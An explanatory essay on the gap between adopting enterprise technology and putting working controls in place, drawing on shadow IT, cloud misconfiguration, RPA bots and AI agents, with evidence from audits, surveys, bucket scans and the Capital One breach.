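# Why organizations adopt risky automation faster than controls: evidence from earlier waves of enterprise technology

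## What is the gap between adoption and control, and how is it measured?

Organizations often start using a new technology before they can see, limit or stop what it does. The control gap is the difference between how widely a technology is used and how widely its intended controls are working. The US General Services Administration (GSA) began using software bots in 2018 and had 119 active by December 2022. Its policy required baseline monitoring of the bots, a weekly review of their activity logs and a yearly review of each bot. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the agency did none of the three.

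Some gap is normal, because people often learn what a control has to prevent only by using the technology, and a company that waited for complete controls would adopt very little. The gap becomes a problem when it stays wide for years or includes systems that can do expensive damage. Telling a normal gap from a problematic one requires measuring both adoption and the state of controls, and the state of controls is usually harder to measure.

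### Controls, coverage and defaults

A control is any measure that limits, records, checks or stops what a system or its user does, such as an approval, a permission limit, a log review or an off switch. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word in a similarly broad way, for any countermeasure that manages information security risk.

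Auditors commonly sort controls into preventive, detective and corrective ones. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) gives the example of an office purchase, which involves all three. As a preventive control, a supervisor has to approve the purchase before anyone places the order. As a detective control, accounting staff compare the order, invoice and delivery record before payment to find errors that have already happened. As a corrective control, staff resolve any mismatch and may change the procedure that let it through.

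The faster a system works, the more damage it can do before a detective control catches the problem. A weekly log review may suit a clerk who handles forty forms a day but come far too late for a bot that handles thousands. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, began asking managers to give priority to preventive controls.

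Coverage is the share of systems in use to which a given control is applied in practice. Symbolic adoption means writing a control into a policy, or even installing it, without using it in daily work. For example, the GSA's policy included a weekly log review, but the review's coverage was zero.

A default setting is the setting a product has if the customer changes nothing. When a supplier makes a default safer, new systems usually start with the safer setting, but the installed base, meaning the systems already running when a new control or setting arrives, keeps the old one until somebody changes it. This helps explain why coverage often rises slowly. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) describes this kind of lag among servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Half of the servers enforced a protection against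 the theft of login credentials, and older servers were less likely to do so.

Customers often keep risky default settings. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, creates certain AI services with long-lived credentials, which are keys that keep working until someone removes them. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 97% of Azure organizations had kept this default. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and its figures describe its own customers.

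### Four earlier waves, and AI agents

Shadow IT is software, hardware or services that staff use for work without the knowledge or approval of the IT department. The practice is about as old as the office computer, and it grew quickly in the 2000s and 2010s, when anyone with a browser could sign up for an online service. Employees and whole departments adopted the technology, and the missing control was approval, or even a record that the technology was in use. In *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) distinguish shadow IT from business-managed IT, which a department runs openly and in agreement with the IT organization. They also found that scholars mostly studied why shadow IT arises until 2015, and mostly studied how organizations could govern it from 2016 on.

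Cloud computing spread over roughly the same years, after Amazon began renting out storage and servers in 2006. Its adopters were often IT staff and software developers who had full approval, but organizations lacked a reliable check on their own settings. A misconfiguration is a setting, chosen or left by the customer, that exposes data or systems even though the product works as designed.

Robotic process automation (RPA) uses rule-following software bots that copy a person's clicks and typing in existing applications. Large organizations adopted it in the second half of the 2010s, often through finance and operations departments, and the White House budget office recommended it to federal agencies in 2018. Many RPA programs had written rules for their bots but monitored the bots too little.

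Software-as-a-service (SaaS) sprawl became a common complaint in the later 2010s. The term means that an organization has accumulated more online software subscriptions, accounts and connections between apps than it can list or manage. Departments and individual employees bought most of these subscriptions one at a time. The missing controls were a complete inventory and a routine for closing accounts that were no longer needed.

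AI agents are the newest case. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps itself, using tools, accounts and data that someone has given it. Definitions differ between fields. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, did not try to settle the matter and instead set conditions that a product had to meet before they would list it:

- It does most of a task without continuous input from the user.
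- It pursues a high-level goal, which in practice meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- It can change things outside the conversation, so it needs write access to a computer and a choice of tools.
- It copes with vague instructions and with tasks that are new to it.

An RPA bot follows a script that a developer fixed beforehand, such as opening a given form, copying a given field and pasting it into another program. Agents pursue a goal without a pre-defined script, according to *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025). An agent runs in a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by this loop. It also defines an agent's action space as everything within the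 agent's reach, including its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. A reviewer can know this action space in advance but has to learn the agent's steps from the logs, whereas a bot's steps can be read before it runs.

### Coverage, delay and harm

Coverage is the simplest way to measure a control gap. It corresponds to what Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri call an implementation measure, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. The result depends on the denominator. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* gave two correct figures for coverage of the AWS credential protection, 47% and 32%. The 47% is an average across organizations, in which a firm with ten servers counts as much as a firm with ten thousand. The 32% is the share of all servers. The lower figure for all servers implies that organizations with many servers had, on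 the whole, protected a smaller share of them.

A more basic difficulty is that an organization can only count systems it knows about. If a company has a control on 90 of the 100 applications on its list, it will report 90% coverage. But if staff also use 50 unlisted applications without the control, the true figure is 60%. Unlisted applications are normal in shadow IT and SaaS sprawl, so a company's own coverage figures will tend to be too high.

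Delay is the time from first use of a technology to a working control. AWS released the credential protection in 2019, and Datadog's *State of AWS Security* later found that 93% of servers did not enforce it. By 2025, about half still did not. Delay can be hard to calculate because nobody may have recorded when use began, especially if it began without permission. An average that includes only systems that already have the control will also understate the delay, because it leaves out those that still lack it. The efficiency measures in the NIST guide are narrower. They track how quickly a control gives useful feedback and how quickly staff then fix the problem.

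Harm, meaning incidents and losses, is what organizations ultimately care about and the hardest of the three to observe. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of mandatory incident reporting in Britain, cites an estimate that only about 3% of cybersecurity incidents become public, and that these are unrepresentative by revenue, industry and type of incident. Schroeder and colleagues warn that internal data are also suspect when only a few parts of an organization report incidents. A new detective control can also make harm appear to increase, since a company that starts reading its logs will find errors it previously missed.

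Coverage can improve a great deal while harm stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical company runs bots and reviews the logs of some of them. In this example, a log review always catches an error in time, and one in twenty unreviewed bots makes a costly error each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in use | 100 | 300 |
| Bots with a log review | 40 | 240 |
| Coverage | 40% | 80% |
| Bots without a log review | 60 | 60 |
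| Expected costly errors | 3 | 3 |

The expected number of costly errors is N × (1 − C) × p, where N is the number of bots, C is coverage and p is the yearly chance of a costly error in a bot without a review. This gives 100 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 in the first year and 300 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 3 in the second. A manager could truthfully present the doubling of coverage as a success, but the number of bots tripled. The expected number of errors falls only if the uncovered share shrinks by a larger factor than the number of bots grows.

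Real systems also differ in how much damage they can do. If staff review the easiest bots first and leave the ten that make payments until last, they may reach 90% coverage while most of the possible loss remains. Coverage also doesn't measure how good the reviews are, so Schroeder and colleagues use a separate category, effectiveness, for whether a control achieves its purpose.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

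Evidence about the size of the gap between adoption and control is weaker the more it depends on what people choose to report. Technical measurement of running systems is the strongest, followed by independent audits, academic studies and surveys of managers. This order is a starting point, because a careful interview study can explain why employees avoid a control, which a scan of their servers cannot show.

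In a technical measurement, software reads the actual settings or logs. Datadog's figures are collected this way, so they don't depend on managers' memory or optimism. However, they cover only organizations that pay Datadog for monitoring or security products. There are thousands of these, but they may well be more careful than average. The figures also omit any system that nobody connected to the monitoring product. Study design affects results too. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and found careful studies that contradict one another on which algorithm best detects intrusions. Le attributes the contradiction mainly to how the researchers set up their tests, and recommends checking technical evidence against organizational evidence and stating the population to which a result applies.

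Independent auditors examine documents and system records and interview the staff responsible, so they can compare what an organization claims with what it does. In New Jersey's scheme, they assess whether controls exist, are well designed and operate, but the audit itself does not count as a control. Mondaq's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* recounts that the department's inspector general supported five investigations of contractors that had certified their own compliance with security rules, and identified common weaknesses. Five cases under investigation cannot show how many contractors overstate their compliance. Audits generally examine one place in detail, often one that auditors picked because they expected problems, and the GSA auditors cautioned against projecting from the systems they sampled to the rest.

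Academic researchers usually describe their methods and have nothing to sell, but their samples can be weak. *Unaware, Unfunded and Uneducated* (2023), a systematic review of research on cybersecurity in small and medium-sized firms, found that only 19 of 102 studies using surveys or interviews gave a response rate. Of the studies that reported a sample size, 40% had fewer than 25 participants.

Surveys of managers come last. Much of what the public knows about control gaps comes from surveys that security companies run or pay for, and these companies have an interest in alarming results. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware techniques and defenses, noted that vendors had drawn criticism for over-reporting, which makes threats look larger and may help sales. It also said that most survey answers tend to come from large companies, which have the resources to gather the data.

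The best-known series shows why such surveys need careful interpretation even when the researchers are open about their methods. For IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security software, sponsored and analyzed the work. Only 37% of these organizations said they encrypt sensitive data both in storage and in transit. This figure doesn't show that a lack of encryption causes breaches, because the study included no organizations without a breach, and the share among them might be just as low.

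The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), lists further limits in its methods pages. The researchers chose the sample by judgment, so margins of error do not apply. They believed it leaned toward organizations with mature security programs, and they did not test whether those that declined to take part differed. Respondents described their own organizations and may not have answered accurately.

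The sample also changes every year, which makes trends unreliable. IBM reports that ransomware incidents rose from 34% to 39% between the two editions. If these are shares of all the roughly 600 organizations in each year, random sampling alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in fourteen. These samples were not random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Estimates of money lost are even less reliable, because a few victims bear most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley found in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that one or two answers can account for most of a survey's estimated total. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million.

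## Why do employees adopt tools that nobody has approved?

Employees usually turn to unapproved software to finish work that the approved tools make slow or impossible. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists ordinary needs such as more storage space, a chat tool or a way to share files with another organization, and describes malice as a rare cause. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports similar reasons for using unapproved AI tools. The employee benefits the same day, while the possible harm, such as a data leak, may never happen and falls mostly on the employer.

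### From shared computers to personal cloud accounts

Office staff were working around their computer departments before most of them had their own computers. In the 1970s, companies began to offer timesharing, in which many people use one central computer from separate terminals. Rockart and Flannery (1981), in *The Management of End User Computing*, interviewed about thirty users at a large technology manufacturer they called APEX. Staff there used timesharing to build programs outside the data-processing department's normal procedures, though this was not strictly shadow IT because the company allowed timesharing. By the time of the study, APEX had over 3,000 timesharing users, and their computing took up 25% of the data-processing operating budget, up from nothing in the early 1970s.

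All the users complained that the central department responded too slowly, and Rockart and Flannery thought this was quite possibly the main reason for the growth. One programmer said the department would take at least eight months to start on a request. Design and programming might then take years, by which time the need would probably have changed. APEX also capped the number of professional programmers, but other departments could hire or train their own and list them as financial analysts or market researchers.

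APEX did have documentation standards for these programs, but they covered only business-critical systems. Users decided which systems were critical, so staff rarely applied the standards. One undocumented model, maintained by a single person, produced the targets used for the sales force's bonuses. Benson (1983), in *A Field Study of End User Computing*, interviewed 67 users and 19 IT professionals in St. Louis and found a similar sequence. Use was already growing quickly, and IT departments were trying to write policies in response.

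Spreadsheets let staff do this kind of programming on the desktop, without a central computer. Murphy (2008), in *Spreadsheet Hell*, cites a 2004 survey in which every responding company used spreadsheets, and adds that companies generally had no identifiable person in charge of them. According to *Enterprise Spreadsheet Management* (2008), businesses most often rejected formal management because they saw their spreadsheets as short-term solutions. Yet some spreadsheets still in use contained code from the 1995 version of Excel. A member of the support staff at APEX had likewise complained about "prototypes" that lasted for years. Calling a tool temporary gives its maker a reason to skip the controls, and once the tool works, there is no incentive to add them.

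Cloud services then removed the need to install or buy anything. *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Allen, Burton and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2012 figure that 20% of business employees kept company documents on public services such as Dropbox, and a 2013 survey in which 80% of employees admitted to using online applications without approval. The paper does not describe either sample, so the figures show little more than that the practice was common. About half of those who used unapproved applications in the 2013 survey said they did so because these applications were more familiar and comfortable to use.

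### Enablers, motivators and missing barriers

Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 scientific works and sorted the causes of unapproved technology into three groups. Enablers let staff get a tool themselves, motivators make them want to, and missing barriers mean nothing stops them.

| Group | Cause | Example | Share of works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Technology is easy to get | A cloud service that needs no installation | 21% |
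| Enabler | Staff have IT skills | Employees who grew up with computers | 17% |
| Motivator | The IT department and the business are out of step | Heavy paperwork even for a small pilot project | 41% |
| Motivator | Official systems fall short | A rigid company-wide system | 41% |
| Motivator | The IT department is slow | A long wait for a new application | 21% |
| Missing barrier | Few effective restrictions | No policy that covers shadow IT | 12% |
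| Missing barrier | Staff don't know the rules | A policy that few employees have read | 8% |

The causes work together. Suppose a salesperson has to send a client a file too large for the company's email system. A free storage account makes this possible, the client's deadline makes it attractive, and the company has neither blocked the service nor told staff to avoid it. If any one of these conditions changed, the salesperson might do something else. The company has little influence over the first, however, because it cannot make consumer technology harder to use.

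The table shows the share of publications that discuss each cause, not how often each cause operates. Researchers may have written less about missing rules because they found unhappy users more interesting. Individual studies in the review suggest that missing barriers are common. In one study, four of nine organizations had no policy covering shadow IT. In another, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

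Klotz and colleagues distinguish shadow IT from business-managed IT, and the same tool can move from one to the other. A forecasting tool that a finance department builds in secret becomes business-managed IT once the department discloses it and agrees with the IT organization on who looks after it. The IT organization has to know about the tool before it can check its security, or run the platform underneath while finance designs the application.

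Tools that the IT department has not approved often have the support of colleagues or managers, and an employee who follows a boss's suggestion may not feel that they are breaking a rule. *The social side of shadow IT and its impacts* (Mallmann, Maçada and Montesdioca, 2019) surveyed 286 administrative employees at different companies and found that people used more shadow IT when they felt that colleagues and managers supported it. The companies' own IT managers sent out the questionnaire, which may have made some respondents cautious. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (Kelso, Soshitaishvili and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 375 American educators who had used unapproved apps, and 290 of them had learned about such apps from colleagues. Seven of the 21 school and university administrators in a follow-up survey had recommended unapproved tools themselves.

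### Staff who know the risks

Many people understand the risks of unapproved tools and use them anyway, so lack of awareness cannot be the whole explanation. The most detailed evidence comes from *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), a case study of the Dutch branch of a large professional-services firm with more than 5,000 employees. The researchers invited 2,000 employees to take an anonymous survey in spring 2023 and analyzed 450 complete responses. They then interviewed 32 employees for 20 to 35 minutes each.

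The firm's policy required staff to use its own tools for work, but employees could install other software if they typed in a reason. The firm checked installed software against a blocklist and emailed anyone who violated it. The policy implicitly allowed private use, which the firm's monitoring could not distinguish from business use.

Up to 63% of respondents reported using software from outside the firm's official range, depending on the type of software and its purpose. That figure includes private use of a work computer, so it overstates how many people put company data at risk. About 24% used private devices or personal email for work.

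Every type of shadow IT appeared across departments and ranks, but some tools were more common in certain groups. Management used more unapproved conferencing tools on client projects than support departments did, and senior managers used more than junior staff. Van Acken and colleagues' explanation is that senior people win and run client projects and have to join calls on whatever system the client uses, while support staff mostly deal with colleagues. Managers were also more likely to use specialist tools for data analysis and remote access. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in the use of self-made solutions, such as spreadsheets and small applications.

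The survey analysis tested each combination of tool, purpose and group separately, so chance may account for some of the weaker differences. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between ranks in conferencing tools, because a gap that large would appear in only about one sample in 4,000 if rank made no difference. The effect was still small, and the survey reached too few people in the IT department to support strong conclusions about them.

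Of the 32 participants interviewed, ten said they used shadow IT because they needed a function the approved tools lacked. Eight cited habit, five described getting around an obstacle such as a blocked website, and four said a client had required a particular tool. Twenty-three mentioned data leaks as a risk of shadow IT, and 14 mentioned malware.

Employees at the firm could seek approval for a tool by submitting it to an online service desk for checks on licensing, the vendor and compliance, but those who knew the policy seldom did. One manager explained that the IT department might refuse, leaving the team unable to do the client's project, and described asking as "a negotiation you need to win". Another employee said that nobody could tell a client that the work was unfinished, so people under deadline sometimes broke the policy.

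Other participants thought the risk did not apply to them. Six believed that the firm's existing protections would catch anything dangerous. Five were reassured by years of use without problems, including some whose whole team had relied on a tool for so long that newcomers treated it as standard. Some client-facing staff worked on laptops supplied by the client, so the client bore the risk and was responsible for updates.

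Van Acken and colleagues grouped these attitudes into ten "mindsets", four cautious and six risk-taking. Of the 32 participants, 23 made cautious statements and 22 made risk-taking ones, so at least 13 must have made both. This makes it hard to divide a workforce into careful and careless employees, since the same person may worry about data leaks in general and still upload a file when a client is waiting.

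The study covers one firm with a highly educated staff, and the participants volunteered. The researchers could not match interviews to survey answers, and they did not interview anyone from the IT department. Seventeen of the 32 interviewees did not know the policy, so employees can know the danger without knowing the rule. Kelso and colleagues found similar behavior in a very different workplace. Sixty-two of their educators kept using apps despite security or privacy concerns, because they had no alternative or depended on the apps too heavily. Only 24 of the 375 educators had mentioned security or privacy as a criterion for choosing an app.

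### Do evaluators punish shadow IT?

An employee might reasonably expect a good result to excuse a broken rule. Allen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with students at an American business school. Each participant played a regional director and set a store manager's annual bonus at between 0% and 33% of a $64,000 salary. The researchers randomly varied whether the manager had used the corporate information system or a self-built one that the IT staff had not approved, and whether the store had beaten or missed its profit target. All participants read that company policy required approved systems. After removing 125 people who gave a wrong answer about the store's performance, the researchers had 526 responses.

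| Average bonus, as a share of salary | Approved system | Shadow IT |
|---|---|---|
| Store missed its target | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Store beat its target | 16.6% | 15.2% |

Beating the target raised the bonus by nearly five percentage points, or about $3,000. Evaluators gave managers who used shadow IT about $720 less when the store missed its target and about $950 less when it did well. Allen and colleagues had expected evaluators to reward managers who broke the rule and succeeded, and to punish those who broke it and failed, but they found no significant interaction between shadow IT use and the store's results (p = 0.383).

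The penalty is clear only when the two outcomes are pooled. Within each outcome, the difference between the systems is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The participants were 22 years old on average and had about two and a half years of work experience. Allen and colleagues did not tell them that the self-built system had caused the good or bad result. A real manager who has seen a failing project recover because of an unapproved tool, and whose bonus depends on that project, may be more forgiving.

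Even so, the figures help to show when such a penalty would deter someone. Averaged over the table, hitting the target is worth 4.8 percentage points of salary and shadow IT costs 1.3. If the evaluator always finds out about the tool, an employee who cares only about the bonus gains from using it only if it raises the chance of hitting the target by more than 1.3 / 4.8, or about 27 percentage points, which few tools could do. This threshold falls in proportion to the chance that the evaluator finds out, so if that chance is one in four, the threshold is about 7 points.

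A penalty of this size therefore deters people mainly when they expect to be found out, and it also gives them a reason to hide the tool. Allen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why shadow systems stay hidden. The NCSC similarly warns employers that if they punish one person, colleagues will be slower to admit to their own unapproved tools. The employer may then record fewer violations but have a less accurate list of the tools its staff use.

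Direct evidence on sanctions is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* (Nguyen, 2023) surveyed employees online, mostly through LinkedIn. People were more inclined to use shadow IT if they expected it to improve their performance, found it easy to use and thought that others approved, while sanctions had no measurable influence. The survey measured intentions, which may differ from behavior. In Kelso and colleagues' study, only 33 of the 107 educators who had received formal warnings changed what they did. That study has no comparison group, and administrators described the policies as rarely enforced, so it is weak evidence of what a consistently enforced rule would achieve. The threat of punishment can also do little to deter employees who don't know that a rule exists.

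### The case for shadow IT as innovation

Some researchers argue that employers should welcome shadow IT, because the people who do a job often know best which tools would improve it. Silic, Silic and Oblakovic (2016), in *Influence of Shadow IT on Innovation in Organizations*, interviewed two executives at a company of 1,500 people that had openly adopted the practice. They then interviewed 15 IT executives elsewhere and collected 320 Twitter posts from 65 chief information officers. All but one of the 15 executives thought organizations should encourage shadow IT. One described a finance employee who used unauthorized programs to write a small application, which automated a process that had involved six people. The dissenter thought no innovation could justify the risks.

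These examples are useful, but Silic and colleagues spoke only to executives and did not measure any savings. They also did not count the self-built tools that failed or leaked data, and an executive is more likely to remember the finance application than a dozen abandoned spreadsheets. Some of their best evidence concerns tools that were no longer hidden. One executive's organization let anyone build a mobile app, checked its security and privacy, and then offered it in the company's app store. Klotz and colleagues call this kind of arrangement business-managed IT. The example supports letting staff build tools openly much more strongly than letting them do so in secret.

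Evidence from users themselves is more direct. In a laboratory experiment, *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015) found that shadow system users performed significantly better than non-users. The users were also more intrinsically motivated, so they might have done better with any system. They also accepted excuses for breaking rules more readily. *On the benefits of consumer IT in the workplace*, a survey of 147 employees, likewise found higher performance among employees who used their own technology at work, but they rated their own performance. Mallmann and colleagues also relied on self-ratings.

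A more modest defense treats shadow IT as a sign of unmet need. The NCSC takes this view and advises security staff to find out what need the tool was meeting. The long waits at APEX and the missing functions at the Dutch firm both support it. But some shadow IT does not indicate an unmet need. Eight of the Dutch interviewees used a tool out of habit, and an employee may prefer a familiar storage service even when the official one is just as good. Haag and colleagues, quoted by Klotz and colleagues, found that people who used shadow systems and people who did not considered the mandatory system equally useful. Improving the official system may therefore reduce shadow IT less than its managers hope.

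A tool can also help its user and still do the organization more harm than good. Klotz and colleagues list duplicated systems, inconsistent data and dependence on the one or two employees who built the tool. These problems tend to appear later and affect other people, such as a colleague who inherits an undocumented spreadsheet or an administrator who has to trace forgotten accounts. In one study they reviewed, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, compared with four of the ten business managers.

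## Why did cloud data stay exposed when protections existed?

Employees who use unapproved tools bypass the IT department's checks, but companies that exposed data in the cloud had often approved the service themselves. The service came with working protections, which staff switched off or set too loosely. They often didn't notice, because opening storage to strangers doesn't change how well it works for its owner.

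### Who secures what

Cloud providers split security work with their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls AWS's part security "of" the cloud, which covers buildings, hardware and networks. The customer's part is security "in" the cloud, and its size depends on the service. A customer who rents a server has to update its operating system, maintain its applications and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. Amazon's storage service, S3, leaves the customer with less to do because AWS runs the operating system too, but the customer still decides who can read or change the files. AWS cannot easily decide this itself, since a file might be a product photo meant for everyone or a patient's medical record.

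Before the cloud, a team that needed a server usually had to request a budget, wait for delivery and ask an administrator to install the machine behind the company's firewall. This process gave several people a chance to ask what the server was for, although it wasn't designed as a security control. A developer with an AWS account can create a "bucket", a container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service, in a few minutes by choosing a name and a region. Continella, Polino and colleagues observe in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (2018) that such services make developers less dependent on skilled system administrators. They add that mistakes have also become more serious. A wrong permission in the cloud can expose data to the whole internet, while the same error on an internal file server exposes it to people inside the company's network.

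### How a private bucket becomes public

New S3 buckets are private. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes the settings that determine whether they stay private:

- An access control list (ACL) belongs to a bucket or a single file and grants permissions to accounts or groups. The group "AllUsers" means everyone on the internet. The group "AuthenticatedUsers" sounds like the company's own staff, but it includes anyone with an AWS account.
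- A bucket policy is a set of rules for a whole bucket or part of it. The rules can contain wildcards, such as an asterisk that stands for any person or program.
- Block Public Access overrides public permissions in the other two. A customer can apply it to a bucket, an account or a whole organization, and S3 enforces the strictest combination. AWS's *ACCT.08* guidance notes that it is on by default only for buckets created since April 28, 2023.

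If Block Public Access is off, a public permission in either an ACL or a policy is normally enough to expose files. Listing a bucket's contents and reading its files require separate permissions, so a stranger may be able to see the file names but not open the files.

Suppose a developer at a retailer puts product photos in a new bucket, next to a folder of customer records. The company's website tries to load a photo and gets an "access denied" error. The developer could give the website's server permission to read the photo folder but, under time pressure, writes a policy that lets anyone read every file in the bucket. The photos appear, and the developer moves on. Anyone who knows or guesses a file's address can now download the customer records. If the policy also lets anyone list the bucket's files, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can get those addresses.

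A permission that is too loose can last for years because it causes no error, whereas one that is too strict causes an error at once and somebody fixes it. Turning on Block Public Access at the account level makes S3 reject a developer's attempt to add a public policy, but it does not delete public permissions that already exist. If an administrator turns the setting off years later to solve some other problem, a forgotten public policy takes effect again.

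This explanation has some support, though none of these studies measured how often troubleshooting was the cause. Datadog suggested in its 2022 study of AWS customers that teams write looser policies after too many "access denied" errors. *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings* (Prince, 2013) reports a similar guess by a researcher at the security company Rapid7. Continella and colleagues cite research on system operators that found permissions wrongly assigned through lack of knowledge or experience to be among the most frequent misconfigurations.

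### What the scans found

Anyone can test whether an S3 bucket exists, because its name is part of a web address. S3 returns one response if the bucket doesn't exist, another if it is private, and a list of files if it is public. Researchers can therefore try millions of names and count each type of response.

Continella and colleagues searched for S3 buckets between February and June 2018. They found 132,686 by guessing names from short letter combinations and altered dictionary words, another 2,468 through links on popular websites, and 105,307 in records of past internet address lookups. To test whether a public bucket's files were readable, they sampled up to 30 files and requested each one's header without downloading the contents. To test whether strangers could write to a bucket, they tried to upload a note explaining the problem to the owner.

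| Scan | Buckets found | Public | With readable files | Writable by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, 2013 | 12,328 | 16% | Not given | Not given |
| HTTPCS, 2018 | 100,000 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | 240,461 | 14% | 11% | 3% |

Percentages in the table are shares of the buckets found. Tripwire reported the HTTPCS results, and both companies sell security products. HTTPCS counted a bucket as public if it gave strangers any access, whereas the other two scans counted buckets whose contents anyone could list. The differences between the rows are therefore weak evidence of whether the problem grew or shrank.

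Writable buckets are rarer than readable ones, but they can harm people who have never heard of the bucket's owner. In February 2018, a *Los Angeles Times* website was serving code that used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, because a misconfigured bucket let outsiders overwrite its files. Continella and colleagues identified 191 websites that outsiders could tamper with through the buckets the sites relied on.

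Many owners make buckets public on purpose, for example to host a website or share a data set, and a scan cannot show which buckets are public by mistake. In *Stratosphere* (2021), Cable, Gregory and colleagues examined 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and the Chinese provider Alibaba. They found file names that suggested sensitive content, such as private keys or database copies, in 10.6% of the public buckets. The true share could be higher or lower because the researchers did not open the files. They would have missed a customer list named "spring.csv" and counted a database copy that contained only test data.

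Scans also miss buckets with hard-to-guess names, so the percentages describe only the buckets that researchers found. Cable and colleagues tried to reduce this bias with methods from password cracking. They trained programs on real bucket names, which often combine ordinary words with random characters. Among public buckets, those with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were twice as likely as the others to have a hard-to-guess name, so simple guessing would make exposure look rarer than it is.

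Cable and colleagues argue on this basis that earlier work greatly underestimated the problem. But their comparison is not entirely fair to Continella and colleagues, because Cable's team had to rebuild the earlier name generator without knowing its exact settings. Over 99% of the valid names guessed by the rebuilt version had three or four characters, whereas in the original study, single dictionary words and their variations produced 93% of the buckets found by guessing.

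Datadog could see its customers' settings directly, so it did not have to guess bucket names. It found that only 2% of buckets were public in 2022, but 36% of organizations using S3 had at least one public bucket. Both figures can be true because organizations have many buckets. If every bucket independently had a 2% chance of being public, an organization with 22 buckets would have a 36% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.98²² ≈ 0.36). With 100 buckets, the chance would be 87%. Real exposures are not independent, since one careless team may open several buckets, but a large organization can easily have a public bucket even when the error rate is low.

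Attackers use the same guessing methods. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes an experiment that used more than 100 public buckets as bait. Unsolicited visitors found the buckets by guessing their exact names, and people with malicious intent read the sensitive files.

### The Capital One breach

One of the best-known cloud breaches did not involve a public bucket. In 2019, an attacker copied data from private buckets belonging to Capital One, a large American bank. The bank used a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, on its AWS systems. Krebs on Security (2019) explains how the attack worked:

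1. A misconfiguration let the attacker trick the firewall into relaying requests to systems that outsiders could not reach directly. This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).
2. The attacker used it to reach the metadata service, which gives each rented server information about itself, including temporary credentials for other AWS services. The request came through the bank's own server, so the metadata service supplied the credentials.
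3. The firewall's credentials carried far more permissions than it needed. They allowed their holder to list the files in the bank's buckets and read them.
4. The attacker used the credentials to copy the data. To S3, these were valid requests from an authorized part of the bank's own system.

The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada (CircleID, 2019). The stolen data included names, addresses, birth dates, 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 1 million Canadian Social Insurance numbers and details of 80,000 linked bank accounts (Poston, *Lessons learned*, 2019).

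Capital One learned of the theft on July 17 from a user of GitHub, a site for sharing code. The attacker had posted a file there almost three months earlier, on April 21. According to the FBI's complaint, as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the file contained three commands and a list of more than 700 folders or buckets.

Burnson (2022) reported that a jury had convicted the Capital One attacker, a former AWS employee, of seven federal crimes. The attacker had written a tool that searched for misconfigured AWS accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers, so one person could search for the same mistake across many companies at once. It is unclear how many accounts the tool checked, so we can't tell from the number of victims how common the weakness was.

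In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank had failed to establish effective risk assessment processes before it moved its IT operations to the cloud around 2015. The OCC also criticized its network security, its protection against data leaks and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses and not reported others effectively. When they did raise concerns, the board sometimes failed to hold managers accountable. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

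Capital One therefore had staff whose job was to find control gaps, and they found some, but the managers and directors responsible for fixing them did not act effectively. The breach came roughly three to four years after the bank failed to set up proper risk assessment, which gives a rough measure of the delay. The OCC did not find that a better risk assessment would have caught this particular firewall error, and a regulator that examines a bank after a huge loss is likely to find failings. In a second order, the OCC required the bank to submit a comprehensive risk assessment before any further material change to its technology, which restored at this one company some of the review that renting servers had made easy to skip.

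### What IMDSv2 changes

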